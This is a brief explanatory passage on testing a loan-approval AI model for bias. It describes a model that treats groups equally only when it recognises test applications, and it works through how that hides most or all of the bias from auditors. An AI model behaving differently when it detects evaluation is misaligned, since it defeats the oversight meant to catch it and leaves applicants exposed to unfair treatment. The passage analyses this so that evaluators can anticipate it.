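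If a model behaves more fairly when it recognizes a test, a loan test will underestimate its bias. Suppose the model treats both groups equally whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of a tester's invented applications. The measured shift would be 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, and detecting it would take about 25 times as many pairs. Even after detecting the shift, the bank would expect 10,000 extra acceptances in 10 million applications, when the true figure would be about 50,000. If the model recognized every invented application, the test would not reveal the bias, however many applications the tester used.
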